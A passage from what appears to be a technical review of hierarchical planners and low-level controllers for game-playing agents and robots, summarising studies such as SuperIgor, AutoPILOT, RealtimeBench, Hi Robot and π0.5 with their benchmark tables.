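SCALAR also needs a symbolic description of the game, including exact inventory counts and the positions of nearby objects. A robot with only a camera doesn't receive data like "iron: 2", and the system can't add a precondition that its vocabulary doesn't cover. SCALAR runs its skills in a fixed order, so the agent doesn't look for the entrance to the mines until it has killed all eight orcs. The tests covered only games that GPT-5 was right about in general, with most of its errors in the amounts, so they don't show whether the method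 would work in a game where, for example, wood came from stones.

### Training the planner on the agent's results

SCALAR keeps the language model frozen and stores its corrections in the skill descriptions. SuperIgor, a system by Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, changes the language model instead. They tested it in CrafText, a crafting game in which the agent follows instructions such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". Training runs in cycles:

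1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lists the subtasks in the instructions and works out which ones depend on others. It then writes several possible plans for each instruction.
2. An agent learns to follow the plans with PPO. It starts with plans that have a single subtask, then moves on to plans with no more than one subtask it hasn't mastered.
3. The system runs the agent many times on each plan and records how often it succeeds.
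4. The language model trains on pairs of plans for the same instruction, so that it becomes more likely to write the more successful plan. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

The next cycle keeps the plans that the updated model ranks highest. When the instruction was to make a stone pickaxe and mine coal, a plan that worked 86% of the time rose to the top of the ranking, while plans that worked about 68% of the time stayed at the bottom.

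To check whether this did more than give the agent extra practice, Volovikova and colleagues compared three systems after the same amount of reinforcement learning. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did everything in the instruction and triggered no other achievements.

| Planner | Instructions seen in training | New combinations of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 30% | 11% |
| Fixed, with weak plans filtered out | 34% | 10% |
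| Trained on the agent's results | 36% | 17% |

When the planner was held fixed, tripling the agent's practice did not improve results further. On familiar instructions, filtering out weak plans worked almost as well as training the planner, so training helped mainly on new instructions. The differences are small, and the comparison has no error margins.

An experiment in *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) suggests a similar benefit in robot manipulation. Turning off replanning initially lowered a two-level agent's performance by about 6%. After three rounds of training both levels on the agent's own attempts, the drop was only about 3%. The planner's first plans had improved, so the agent relied less on revising them.

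With a frozen planner, corrections are also stored outside the language model, where people can read them. When SCALAR corrects the amount of iron in a recipe, the change improves every plan that uses that recipe. Developers can switch to a better language model and keep the corrections. SuperIgor's corrections are in the model's weights, so developers would have to repeat the training for a new model. In its reported experiments, two cycles of language-model work took about 32 hours of computing time, on top of 120 hours for the agent.

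SuperIgor's feedback also depends on what the agent can do at the time. A correct plan that is too hard for the agent gets a low success rate and may drop out before the agent can follow it. Volovikova and colleagues describe the training as a mild preference for plans the agent can learn from early, without marking the others as wrong. They acknowledge that when learning stalls, they can't always tell whether the policy or the plans are responsible.

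### Finding the part that failed

A single failed subgoal can be just as ambiguous. If the planner sets the subgoal of obtaining iron and the system judges after a few minutes that the agent has failed, the fault could lie in any of four parts of the system.

| Part at fault | What the record might show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent had no stone pickaxe when it started | Give the same agent a plan that is known to work |
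| Goal interface | The agent went to some coal instead | Send the same subgoal in another form, such as an outline of the iron |
| Low-level policy | The agent reached the iron but failed to mine it | Let a person or a reliable program take over the controls |
| Completion test | The iron was in the inventory, but the test didn't register it | Compare the test's answer with the true state of the game |

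The record alone may not show why the agent failed. An agent that walks to the coal instead of the iron might have misunderstood the subgoal or mistaken the coal for iron. If it goes to the iron once someone outlines it, both explanations are still possible, because the outline could have clarified the subgoal or made the iron easier to recognize.

Repeating the attempt can separate bad luck from an impossible subgoal, but only if the low-level policy is reliable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the subgoal is impossible, and that the policy otherwise succeeds 80% of the time. If each attempt is independent, then after three failures the chance that the subgoal is impossible is

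0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³) ≈ 93%

Mistakes in a plan are harder to detect when the policy is weak. SCALAR moves on to the next skill once the policy succeeds 30% of the time, and at that level the same three failures raise the chance that the plan is mistaken to only 24%.

The planner's response to failure can also help show whether the planner or the agent carrying out its commands is at fault. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which deals with teams of language-model agents, attributes the failure to the planner if it keeps giving the same command despite error messages. If the planner tries valid alternatives and they also fail, the method attributes the failure to the agent. This rule could wrongly fault the agent when all the alternatives rest on the same false belief. For example, a planner that underestimates how much iron is needed might send the agent to three different mines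 and have it collect too little at each one.

### Mistakes that show up later

The step that visibly fails may not be the one that caused the problem. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for a simulated robot and revise them after seeing the results. In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench but kept missing. A model that received a report only at the end of each attempt repeatedly changed the final reach, but the mistake came earlier, when the program calculated the wrong position for the ring on the wrench.

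The researchers varied the feedback to see what would help the model find such mistakes.

| Feedback | Hanging a tool | Packing syringes | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each attempt | 7% | 90% | 25% |
| After each movement | 45% | 55% | 36% |
| After each skill | 90% | 50% | 52% |

Reports on each movement left out steps that involved no movement, such as estimating where the ring was. Reports on each skill included those steps and their results. But more detail wasn't always better, since the model did best at packing syringes when it had only the overall result.

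*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces each failure to the earliest error from which the robot never recovered, rather than to the last visible error. An error counted as recovered if the robot completed the affected subtask within its next three replanning attempts. For example, if a robot fails to pick up a cup and later tries to put it down, the failed grasp counts as the cause, but if it picks up the cup on a second try and then drops it, the drop does.

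They applied the rule to 81 failures by a simulated robot that moved around a kitchen. AI models suggested a cause for each failure, and people checked the suggestions. Of the failures, 21.0% were attributed to planning, 25.9% to moving the robot into position and 53.1% to handling objects. Three reviewers all agreed on 26 of the 30 failures in a sample.

Wang and colleagues then added a remedy for each type of failure without retraining the VLA that controlled the robot. For example, the planner could look up earlier camera images, and the robot could adjust its position before reaching for something. Success rose from 19% to 47%, and from 18% to 49% in a test on new episodes. These results support the diagnosis, but they can't show that every failure was labelled correctly, because all the remedies were added together.

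A bad decision can also come from missing information. *RoboQuest* (2026) classes an unnoticed error as a wrong decision if the agent had seen the evidence it needed, and as missing evidence otherwise. If the agent tried to look inside a drawer but didn't open it far enough, that counts as an execution failure.

### Replacing one part at a time

The most direct way to find a fault is to replace one part with a version that is known to work. Wang and colleagues' DEPS experiments came close to this by running the planner in a text version of Minecraft that keeps the recipes and mining rules but needs no low-level policy. The success rate on tasks that required iron was 12.6% in the ordinary game and 69.6% in the text version. For getting a diamond, it was 0.6% and 50%, respectively.

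The researchers conclude that the low-level policy was the main cause of the poor results on hard tasks. However, the text version also removes the need to search the terrain and survive, so the difference in results doesn't measure motor skill alone. The planner also contributed to the failures, because it failed to get the diamond half the time even without any movement to control.

SuperIgor's agent completed 43% of the combined instructions when it trained on plans written by people, compared with 21% when it used the system's own plans. Better plans would therefore help a great deal, but the agent still failed more than half the time with the human-written plans.

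Replacing a policy can also hide a mistake in the plan. In the three-iron pickaxe example, a new policy that always picked up spare ore would succeed despite the mistaken recipe. The old policy would then seem to be at fault, even though correcting the recipe would also have solved the problem. Checking the resources used in successful attempts, as SCALAR does, can reveal the mistake.

Language models differ widely in how well they can fix a fault once it has been found. In Chen and colleagues' study, the first programs from Claude Opus 5 at a very high effort setting and GPT-6 Astra had similar success rates, 45% and 43%. After two rounds of the same kind of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and GPT-6 Astra 48%.

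## What happens when the world moves faster than the planner?

Many games keep running while the planner works out its next move. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as it played browser games from screenshots. The median reply took 6.1 seconds, and one in ten took more than 18 seconds. A simple program that reads the screen and presses a key needs about 0.4 seconds per step, so it can act about 15 times during one median reply.

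This delay causes two problems. First, each action responds to an old observation. If a bullet will hit the agent's ship in two seconds, a model that takes six seconds to reply is too late to dodge it. Second, the agent acts too rarely, only about ten times a minute with one action per reply. Putting several actions in each reply reduces the second problem but worsens the first, because the image is even older by the time the agent takes the last action.

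Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish a reply's latency from the age of the action. If the agent observes the game at time t_o, replies at t_r and its action takes effect at t_a, then

latency = t_r − t_o, and action age = t_a − t_o

When a command takes effect, the observation it was based on can be older than the agent's reply time, because the game may accept commands only at certain moments. In one game of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. Turning left was safe when the agent observed the board, but the agent took 824 milliseconds to reply. The snake had moved down by then, and the turn led it into a fatal decoy.

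### The same games with the clock stopped

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench, a set of 180 tasks in six types of game, to measure the effect of the delay. They ran the same tasks with the clock paused and with it running. When the clock is running, the agent's previous command stays in force while it waits for a reply, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy. Scores from 0 to 100 show progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

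They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds per reply on average, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev scores a list of possible actions instead of writing text. The paused averages below are calculated from the scores for each game.

| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, running | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.20 | 29.31 | 6.20 | 21.78 |
| Snake | 42.71 | 39.65 | 0.12 | 14.98 |
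| Tetris | 57.08 | 26.65 | 0.00 | 17.73 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.91 | 25.70 | 0.63 | 10.86 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.00 | 41.59 | 0.10 | 8.63 |
| Bird (flapping through gaps) | 33.20 | 6.93 | 2.00 | 7.07 |
| Average | 43.85 | 28.31 | 1.51 | 13.51 |

GPT-6.1 Sol won five of the six comparisons when the games paused and lost all six when they ran without pausing. In Snake, its median reply took 14 seconds, enough time for the snake to make 21 moves. It scored 0.12, or about one piece of food in ten games.

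Speed alone wasn't enough either. Jev lost half of the score it had earned with the game paused, and the fastest model in the study, at 0.25 seconds per reply, averaged 7.42. The highest-scoring model took 0.82 seconds per reply and averaged 16.62. All the agents received text descriptions of the game, so the scores don't reflect the time and errors involved in reading a screen.

A slow model can still help if it works between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures, try alternatives from saved positions, and write short instructions, for example to release the jump button before jumping again. Jev then played without the slow model. Two rounds raised its average score from 13.51 to 24.19. Testing the advice was essential. In a one-round comparison, Jev scored 13.08 with instructions based only on recorded failures, and 19.35 when the slow model had tried alternatives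 and Jev had tested the drafts. The method needs saved positions to return to, which a physical robot doesn't have.

In *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used coding agents to build 100 small visual games, such as one in which the player enters a code by clicking keys that keep moving, and ran them at different speeds. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth, 57% at a sixty-fourth and 75% when the game paused for each action. At a sixty-fourth of normal speed, a ten-second reply uses only 0.16 seconds of game time, so the 18-point gap between that speed and pausing suggests that some tasks stay hard as long as anything on the screen is moving.

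More reasoning helped mainly when there was time for it. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its pass rate from 58% to 75% in paused games, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed. Speed was a smaller part of the problem for GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, which passed only 29.8% of games even with pauses, averaged over five difficulty levels.

The coding agents designed these games to require quick reactions, and other agents checked them for shortcuts, so the 9% isn't an estimate of how Astra would do in ordinary games. The games were also hard for one of the researchers, who passed 9 of 20. Astra's pass rate rose to 31% at normal speed when it could write and run code. In the game with moving keys, its script found each key by matching images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

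### A planner that writes its own controller

Zhao and colleagues' AutoPILOT, from November 2026, makes such programs a standard part of how an agent plays. It is a harness, the software around a model that determines what the model sees, what it remembers and how its output becomes actions. It builds on an earlier harness, VISTA, which gives the model a visual memory and tools for inspecting past frames but carries out at most one action per call. AutoPILOT works as follows:

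1. The model receives a screenshot, the game clock and its remaining budget.
2. It chooses one of three ways to act. It can send a single primitive action. It can send a macro, a fixed list of up to 200 actions that run without checking the screen. Or it can write a controller, a short Python program that reads the screen and chooses actions by itself.
3. The macro or controller plays while the model waits. A controller can run for up to 120 seconds.
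4. A wake event, such as the end of the program, returns control to the model with a new screenshot.
5. The model keeps the program, replaces it or takes over.

In one recorded episode of the shooting game Praxis Fighter X, the agent lost three times in the first 44 seconds. During that time, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a controller that found the ship by its blue pixels and nearby bullets by their magenta and red ones. The controller steered away from the bullets while firing, and it won 42 seconds later without losing again. The episode took six calls to the model.

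The planner wrote this controller, a low-level policy, during the game, without reinforcement learning, demonstrations or any change to its own weights. Voyager's programs could use helper functions and game data, but AutoPILOT's controllers have to get all their information from the pixels. Because the same model chooses the subgoal and writes the code, it doesn't have to express the subgoal in a form that a separately trained policy can use.

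Two-dimensional browser games suit this approach because a few colour rules can often pick out the important objects. Zhao and colleagues expect such programs to be harder to write for cluttered three-dimensional scenes.

### How much the controllers help

Zhao and colleagues tested AutoPILOT on 120 browser games, 40 each of three types. In hostile games, an idle player loses health, a life or the game. Benign games keep moving but don't punish a player for waiting, and turn-based games change only when the player acts. An agent could restart after losing, but its attempts were limited to a combined total of 100 model calls, 2,000 seconds of game time and 2,000 actions. The table shows success rates for GPT-6.1 Sol over three runs of every game.

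| Games | VISTA, paused | AutoPILOT, paused | VISTA, running | AutoPILOT, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 56.7% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 62.5% |
| Benign | 55.8% | 63.3% | 37.5% | 60.0% |
| Turn-based | 55.8% | 82.5% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| All | 56.1% | 73.1% | 38.3% | 68.6% |

When games kept running during planning, VISTA's performance fell by 17.8 points and AutoPILOT's by 4.5. In these games, VISTA did no better than the 38.9% success rate of a plain harness without its memory and inspection tools. Inspecting an old screenshot more closely doesn't show what has changed since it was taken.

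AutoPILOT also led by 17 points when the games paused, so avoiding delay explains only part of its advantage; it also gets more done with each call. In Trichromat, a turn-based puzzle, GPT-6.1 Sol using AutoPILOT modeled the first room in Python, searched the model for a 25-move solution, tested one move and had a controller carry out the rest. It finished all three rooms in 14 calls. VISTA used a call for every move and ran out of calls in the third room. Across all the games, VISTA had used all 100 of its calls in 208 of its 222 failures.

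The researchers' limit on calls therefore accounts for some of the gap. In a single run of every game, tripling the limit raised VISTA from 37.5% to 55.0% and AutoPILOT from 69.2% to 71.7%, so the gap shrank from about 32 points to 17. GameWorld, a separate set of 170 shorter tasks, isolates the effect of delay better because VISTA rarely runs out of calls there. On those tasks, letting the clock run instead of pausing it lowered VISTA from 84.1% to 42.9%, but AutoPILOT only from 82.9% to 80.0%.

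A slow model hurts AutoPILOT less because its writing speed affects only how soon a working program starts. Zhao and colleagues simulated different speeds on the 80 hostile and benign games. AutoPILOT won 55.0% at 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per second and 63.8% at 200, close to the 66.3% it won with the clock paused. VISTA won 38.8% even at 200. Extra reasoning can also help when it produces a better program. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 improved from 53.3% to 69.2% with AutoPILOT, and from 30.0% to 36.7% with VISTA.

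To find out which part of AutoPILOT mattered, the researchers removed macros and controllers in turn, with the clock running.

| Version | Hostile games | All games |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoPILOT | 62.5% | 68.6% |
| Without macros | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Without controllers | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Without either | 22.5% | 45.8% |

Macros and controllers can largely replace each other. In another test, the model could write controllers, but they couldn't read the screen while they ran. This version won 78 of the 120 games and the full version won 83 in the matching run, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gain over VISTA therefore came from sending many well-timed actions per call. GPT-6.1 Sol can write a low-level policy that reacts to the screen, but in most of these games a timed list of key presses did about as well.

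The agents also needed practice. In hostile games, AutoPILOT won only 11.7% of episodes without a restart, and VISTA won 8.3%. With up to 20 restarts, AutoPILOT won 54.2% and VISTA 15.8%. AutoPILOT used about two calls per attempt and VISTA about eight, so AutoPILOT could make many more attempts. A robot may not be able to tolerate so many failures.

### A slow model advising a fast one

A slow model can also send advice to a fast model that keeps acting. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) pairs two frozen vision-language models of similar size to play Atari games. The fast model chooses an action about 15 times a second, using a small output network trained to imitate expert agents. The slow model produces new advice about once a second, so the fast model uses each piece for about 15 actions.

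Li and Shi tried sending the advice as text and as vectors. In the vector method, called the Latent Bridge, a trained network converts the slow model's internal vectors into eight new ones and puts them before the fast model's usual input. The network is trained to make the fast model choose the same actions as it would after reading the text. The table gives average scores over 12 episodes, and the rule for selecting actions was tuned separately for each method.

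| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With vectors | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 | 319 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 475 | 608 | 25 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 | 452 |
| Seaquest | 57 | 143 | 125 | 138 |
| Q*bert | 65 | 185 | 146 | 125 |
| Enduro | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Space Invaders | 135 | 162 | 142 | 142 |

Scores were higher with vectors than with text by 57% in Ms. Pac-Man and 28% in RoadRunner, and the other five differences could be due to chance. Sending both at once never helped significantly and sharply lowered scores in three games. In RoadRunner, the score was 96% lower than with vectors alone. Li and Shi attribute this to the output network, which had never received both kinds of advice together in training.

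Some of the gains owe less to advice than they appear to. The fast model scored zero in RoadRunner because its output network kept selecting the "do nothing" action. After the researchers retrained that network to handle added text, the fast model scored well without advice, and adding advice made no difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, eight vectors of zeros produced about 40% of the improvement, so part of the benefit came from the extra input positions rather than what the slow model put in them.

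Advice also goes out of date. When the text included the slow model's last three messages instead of only the latest, the agent scored zero in every episode of RoadRunner, a game of dodging obstacles from moment to moment. In a driving simulator, neither kind of advice improved on the fast model alone, even on a route with many junctions, and replacing the vectors with zeros or random numbers made no difference.

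Across the seven Atari games and the driving simulator, vectors tended to help where text helped (correlation 0.93), partly because the vectors learned to imitate the text. Developers can therefore try written advice first and train a bridge only if the advice improves the score.

### Skills compiled before the task

A planner can also finish its reasoning before the agent starts to act. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, from October 2026, a coding agent writes, tests and revises a program for a simulated two-armed robot. The system then freezes the program and tests it on 100 new arrangements of objects. To pass, the program must succeed at least 95 times and never trigger a safety stop, for example by pushing an object out of the work area.

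The main coding agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, wrote seven passing programs covering four of the seven tasks. In 150 further trials of three of these skills, the programs succeeded 148 times with no language model running. They succeeded 147 times when a DeepSeek model read a description of the skill and chose which parts to run, costing less than a tenth of a cent per trial. A successful program cost $4 to $8 to write, or $55 including failed attempts.

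Rare accidents were the main obstacle. Of the 12 programs that succeeded at least 95 times in the main test, five failed it only because of safety stops. No program for stacking three bowls passed in nine attempts with this coding agent. Even a clean record doesn't prove that a program is safe, because one that causes a safety stop in 1% of trials has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without one.

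These trials show that a program can replace repeated reasoning, but not that it can react quickly, because the objects on the robot's table don't move by themselves. The study also didn't test a language model controlling the robot directly on the same tasks, so it can't show how the frozen programs compare in success rate or cost. Unlike AutoPILOT's controllers, these programs can't be rewritten during a task, so the robot fails if neither the program nor its built-in recovery steps can handle an arrangement of objects.

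### When should the planner take over again?

Every return to the planner costs thinking time. Suppose each program plays for T seconds, and the planner then thinks for 6.1 seconds while nothing plays. The share of time in which something is controlling the game is

T / (T + 6.1)

| Time each program plays | Share of time under control |
|---|---|
| 0.4 seconds (one step) | 6% |
| 6.1 seconds | 50% |
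| 60 seconds | 91% |
| 120 seconds | 95% |

A controller that returns control to the planner too early leaves the agent idle while a hostile game continues, and one that returns it too late keeps running after the situation has changed. A faulty controller that runs for the full 120 seconds can send about 300 actions, or 15% of the agent's action budget.

In one set of AutoPILOT's runs, a controller played alone 55.5% of the time, and the model was thinking with no controller running 40.3% of the time. Of the 3,239 restarts after a loss, 24% came while the model was thinking and 74% while a controller was playing alone. Controllers do most of the playing in the most dangerous games, so the 74% doesn't show that they play badly.

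AutoPILOT uses six wake events to decide when the model should take over.

| Wake event | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Handoff | The controller asks for help, for example because it has reached a goal |
| Return | The controller reaches its stopping condition or has an error |
| Macro done | The macro has sent its last action |
| Decision screen | The game is waiting for a choice, such as in a shop |
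| Scene change | Most of the screen has changed and then stayed still |
| Timeout | The program has run for 120 seconds |

The right moment to call the model is hard to detect. A scene change triggers a call only if at least half of the screen differs from how it looked about a second earlier and the new image then holds for three frames. This keeps a flash or constant movement from triggering a call. But a shrinking health bar covers too little of the screen to count as a scene change, so the controller has to check for it. A lost game doesn't trigger a call either while a controller is running. The controller plays the next attempt, which saves a call if the loss was bad luck but repeats the mistake if the program is wrong.

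The compiled skills use a simpler rule. The cheap model writes a plan of up to eight steps, and as soon as a step reports a failure, the system stops and requests a new plan. This works only if the skill can detect its own failure.

After a handoff, AutoPILOT lets the old controller keep playing while the planner thinks, but in 83% of handoffs the controller stopped within a second. Zhao and colleagues tried a version that kept the controller running and called the planner every 120 seconds. The share of thinking time during which a controller was playing rose from 7.8% to 26%, but the agent won 7 of 36 games, compared with 8 for the standard version. One likely reason is that a controller that needs replacing plays too poorly for the extra time to help.

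## Should planning and control be one trained model or two?

In AutoPILOT, the same language model sets the goal and writes the program to achieve it. Developers who train a robot's controller can similarly train a single network to do both jobs, or train one network to plan and another to control movement.

### Hi Robot's two models

A VLA can usually follow a short command such as "pick up the cup", but it may not know what to do when someone with a pickle allergy asks for a vegetarian sandwich. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, therefore put a vision-language model in front of a VLA called π0. The first model takes the camera images and the request and writes a short command, which π0 turns into movement. The two models learn from different versions of the same recordings:

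1. People operate the robots remotely. The researchers cut the recordings into skills lasting one to three seconds and label each one, for example "pick up one piece of lettuce".
2. A larger vision-language model receives the images and the label, and invents a request that could have led to that skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?"
3. The planner learns to predict the label from the images and the request.
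4. The VLA learns to reproduce the recorded movements from the images and the label.

Hi Robot's planner and controller both started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The planner runs again after one second, without testing whether the robot has completed the previous instruction. It also runs immediately if the user speaks, so a remark like "that's not trash" can make the robot put a bowl back on the table.

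Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials of each task. An evaluator who didn't know which system was running judged whether each command suited the request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy averaged over 40% higher than that of GPT-4o, which gave commands to the same VLA. GPT-4o sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while its gripper was full, and once to "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o was given a list of common commands but wasn't trained on the robot's data, so its poor results are weak evidence about separate planners in general.

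When a human expert gave the commands, the VLA carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the failures came from planning. The researchers also trained the VLA on the invented requests and ran it without a planner, and it often cleared the whole table when the user had asked for only some of the items. Writing a short command before moving therefore helped, but the result doesn't show that a second network has to write it. Shi and colleagues suggest combining the two models, which have nearly identical architectures.

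### π0.5's single model

Two months later, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, presented a VLA that writes its own subtasks. Given a task ℓ, such as "clean the bedroom", and an observation o, the network first predicts a subtask ℓ̂, such as "pick up pillow". It then predicts a short run of movements, a:

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) × π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ)

The factor for movement depends on the subtask ℓ̂ but not on the original task ℓ, so the task can affect movement only through the words of the subtask, as in Hi Robot. The network also has a smaller set of weights used only to produce movements, and it updates the subtask less often than the movements.

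π0.5 learned from a mixture of sources.

| Training data | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| About 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes | Movements and subtasks closest to those in the tests |
| Fixed robot arms in other homes | Movements in a wider range of surroundings |
| Laboratory recordings of many kinds of robot | Movements for a wider range of tasks |
| Subtask labels that people added to the robot recordings | Choosing the next subtask |
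| Captions, questions and object locations for web images | Recognising objects, including unfamiliar ones |
| Experts giving a trained robot one spoken or written subtask at a time | Choosing subtasks that the robot can carry out |

Only 2.4% of the examples in π0.5's first stage of training came from mobile robots doing housework, but the model could put away dishes and laundry in three homes that were not in its training data.

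Black and colleagues then compared several ways of choosing subtasks. The full model did best, even beating a human expert who chose the subtasks. The second-best version had the same training but acted without writing a subtask first. A version trained without any subtask data did much worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to predict subtasks, even when the model didn't write them during the task. This is good evidence for joint training, because in a two-model system the planner's training examples don't change the controller's weights.

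GPT-4 did worst, although it too could choose from a list of common subtasks. As in Hi Robot, the planner was both separate and untrained on the robot, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Removing the experts' instructions from π0.5's training also made π0.5 much worse, although they made up only about 11% of its examples of choosing subtasks for mobile robots. Black and colleagues didn't test a separate planner trained on those examples, though one could have been.

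### What matters when the planner is separate

Hu, Shridhar and colleagues tested the parts of two-model systems one at a time in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (June 2026). They treat each command from the planner as an option, which the VLA carries out until a completion test returns control to the planner. Two other parts, a memory of earlier steps and a way of describing the current scene, determine what the planner receives.

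Most of the experiments used a simulated two-armed robot at a table. Short tasks involved moving one object, and long tasks combined several movements, such as putting three cubes into a cup. Reasoning tasks described things indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl". Each category had five tasks, with 200 trials of each.

The standard system used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its planner, with "thinking" mode on so that it reasoned before answering. The planner gave a new command every eight seconds to a VLA with 3 billion parameters. The planner also received a text description of the scene, which drew on the simulator's record of which objects were touching. Each row below the first changes one part of this system.

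| Change | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard system) | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner: Flash without thinking | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite without thinking | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| Planner: Flash-Lite with thinking | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Planner: Pro with thinking | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| VLA: 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
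| VLA: 1 billion, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| Scene: images only | 67.6% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Scene: images and a plain description | 67.9% | 35.7% | 62.8% |
| Scene: description based on object locations | 73.9% | 47.9% | 68.5% |
| Completion: planner predicts the time needed | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Completion: success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Memory: summary of the current attempt | 71.7% | 50.1% | 75.7% |
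| Memory: summary of ten earlier attempts | 79.5% | 60.0% | 80.3% |

Thinking helped the planner more than size did. With thinking on, Flash-Lite, the smallest planner, did at least as well as Pro in every category. These tasks need little specialised knowledge, so a larger planner might still help with tasks that need more, such as using an unfamiliar coffee machine.

The choice of VLA mattered much more, and the worst was the one fine-tuned on demonstrations from the same simulator. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made it less responsive to changes in wording. A planner phrases its commands in many ways, so a controller that can follow only familiar phrasings can make a long plan fail. They confirmed this with different models, using Qwen3-VL to give commands to π0.5 in LIBERO. When they fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction, success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%.

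The success detector improved results on long and reasoning tasks, but it had access to the simulator's internal state. In tests, errors in 10% of its answers did no harm, but performance dropped sharply when it wrongly reported success much more often, because the planner moved on too soon. When no reliable detector is available, the researchers recommend calling the planner every four to eight seconds.

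A plain description of the scene didn't help. A description based on object locations raised success on long tasks by 9 points over images alone, but made no clear difference on reasoning tasks. The number of earlier steps the planner could see hardly mattered, although those results are hard to compare with the others because the standard system scored 58.2% on long tasks there, instead of 52.4%. A summary of ten earlier attempts was more useful. It gave the planner information about what the VLA could and couldn't do without changing either model's weights.

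Finally, the researchers compared a system that combined the best choices with a basic two-model system and with the VLA alone.

| System | Short | Long | Reasoning | Fruits placed by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choices | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Basic choices | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

The basic planner added nothing on short tasks, where the VLA could already follow the instruction. On long tasks, it added 15 points, and choosing its parts well added another 27. The best system had privileged information in simulation but not on the real robot, where it still did well in a small test of five trials. With Qwen3-VL and π0.5 in LIBERO, the best system again came first at 83.8%, followed by the basic planner at 70.0% and the VLA alone at 43.3%.

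Planning still mattered in a test that replaced the VLA with a more reliable controller. This controller was a script that carried out short commands almost perfectly but did nothing if it couldn't parse them. With it, the full system completed about 95% of a set of long tasks. Removing parts of the planning system lowered that rate, in the worst case to nearly zero. The script was stricter about wording than a learned policy would be, so the test probably exaggerates the drop.

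In all of these tests, the objects stayed still while the planner ran. The tests show that a VLA benefits from a planner, but they don't compare a separate planner with one trained as part of the VLA.

### Testing a subtask in imagination

A planner can also do more work before it commits to a command. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, presented a system in August 2026 that compares possible subtasks by predicting their results:

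1. The planner updates its record of what the robot has done and proposes a subtask. If its confidence is high enough, the robot carries out the proposal straight away.
2. Otherwise, the planner proposes several subtasks. For each one, an image generator predicts what the robot's head camera would show afterwards.
3. Another model rates each subtask on a five-level scale from "clearly wrong" to "clearly correct", using the predicted image.
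4. The system keeps the best candidates, extends them with further subtasks and adds up the ratings.
5. A final model considers the surviving sequences and writes the next subtask, which may differ from all the proposals.

If the search makes three proposals at a time, keeps two and goes two steps deep, it needs 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 predicted images. DreamCan passes its imagined images to the low-level policy as goals, but this search uses its images only to help choose a command in words.

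The planner started from a language model with 9 billion parameters and the VLA from one with 2 billion. The VLA trained on 40,115 hours of real-world recordings. The developers compared three ways of using the VLA on real robots, with ten trials per task.

| Task | VLA with the full instruction | With a planner | With a planner and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2 | 4 | not tested |
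| Cook tomato and egg | 0 | 4 | not tested |
| Make milk tea | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Arrange four books by height | not tested | 6 | 9 |

The cooking task shows why a record of earlier steps can matter. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, so policies without a planner tended to add it repeatedly or leave it out, whereas the planner could check its record. To make the record more reliable, the developers trained the planner to use the images to correct histories that had been altered to be behind or ahead of the robot's real progress. In the simulated table tasks, everything the planner needed was usually in view, which may be why a longer memory didn't help there.

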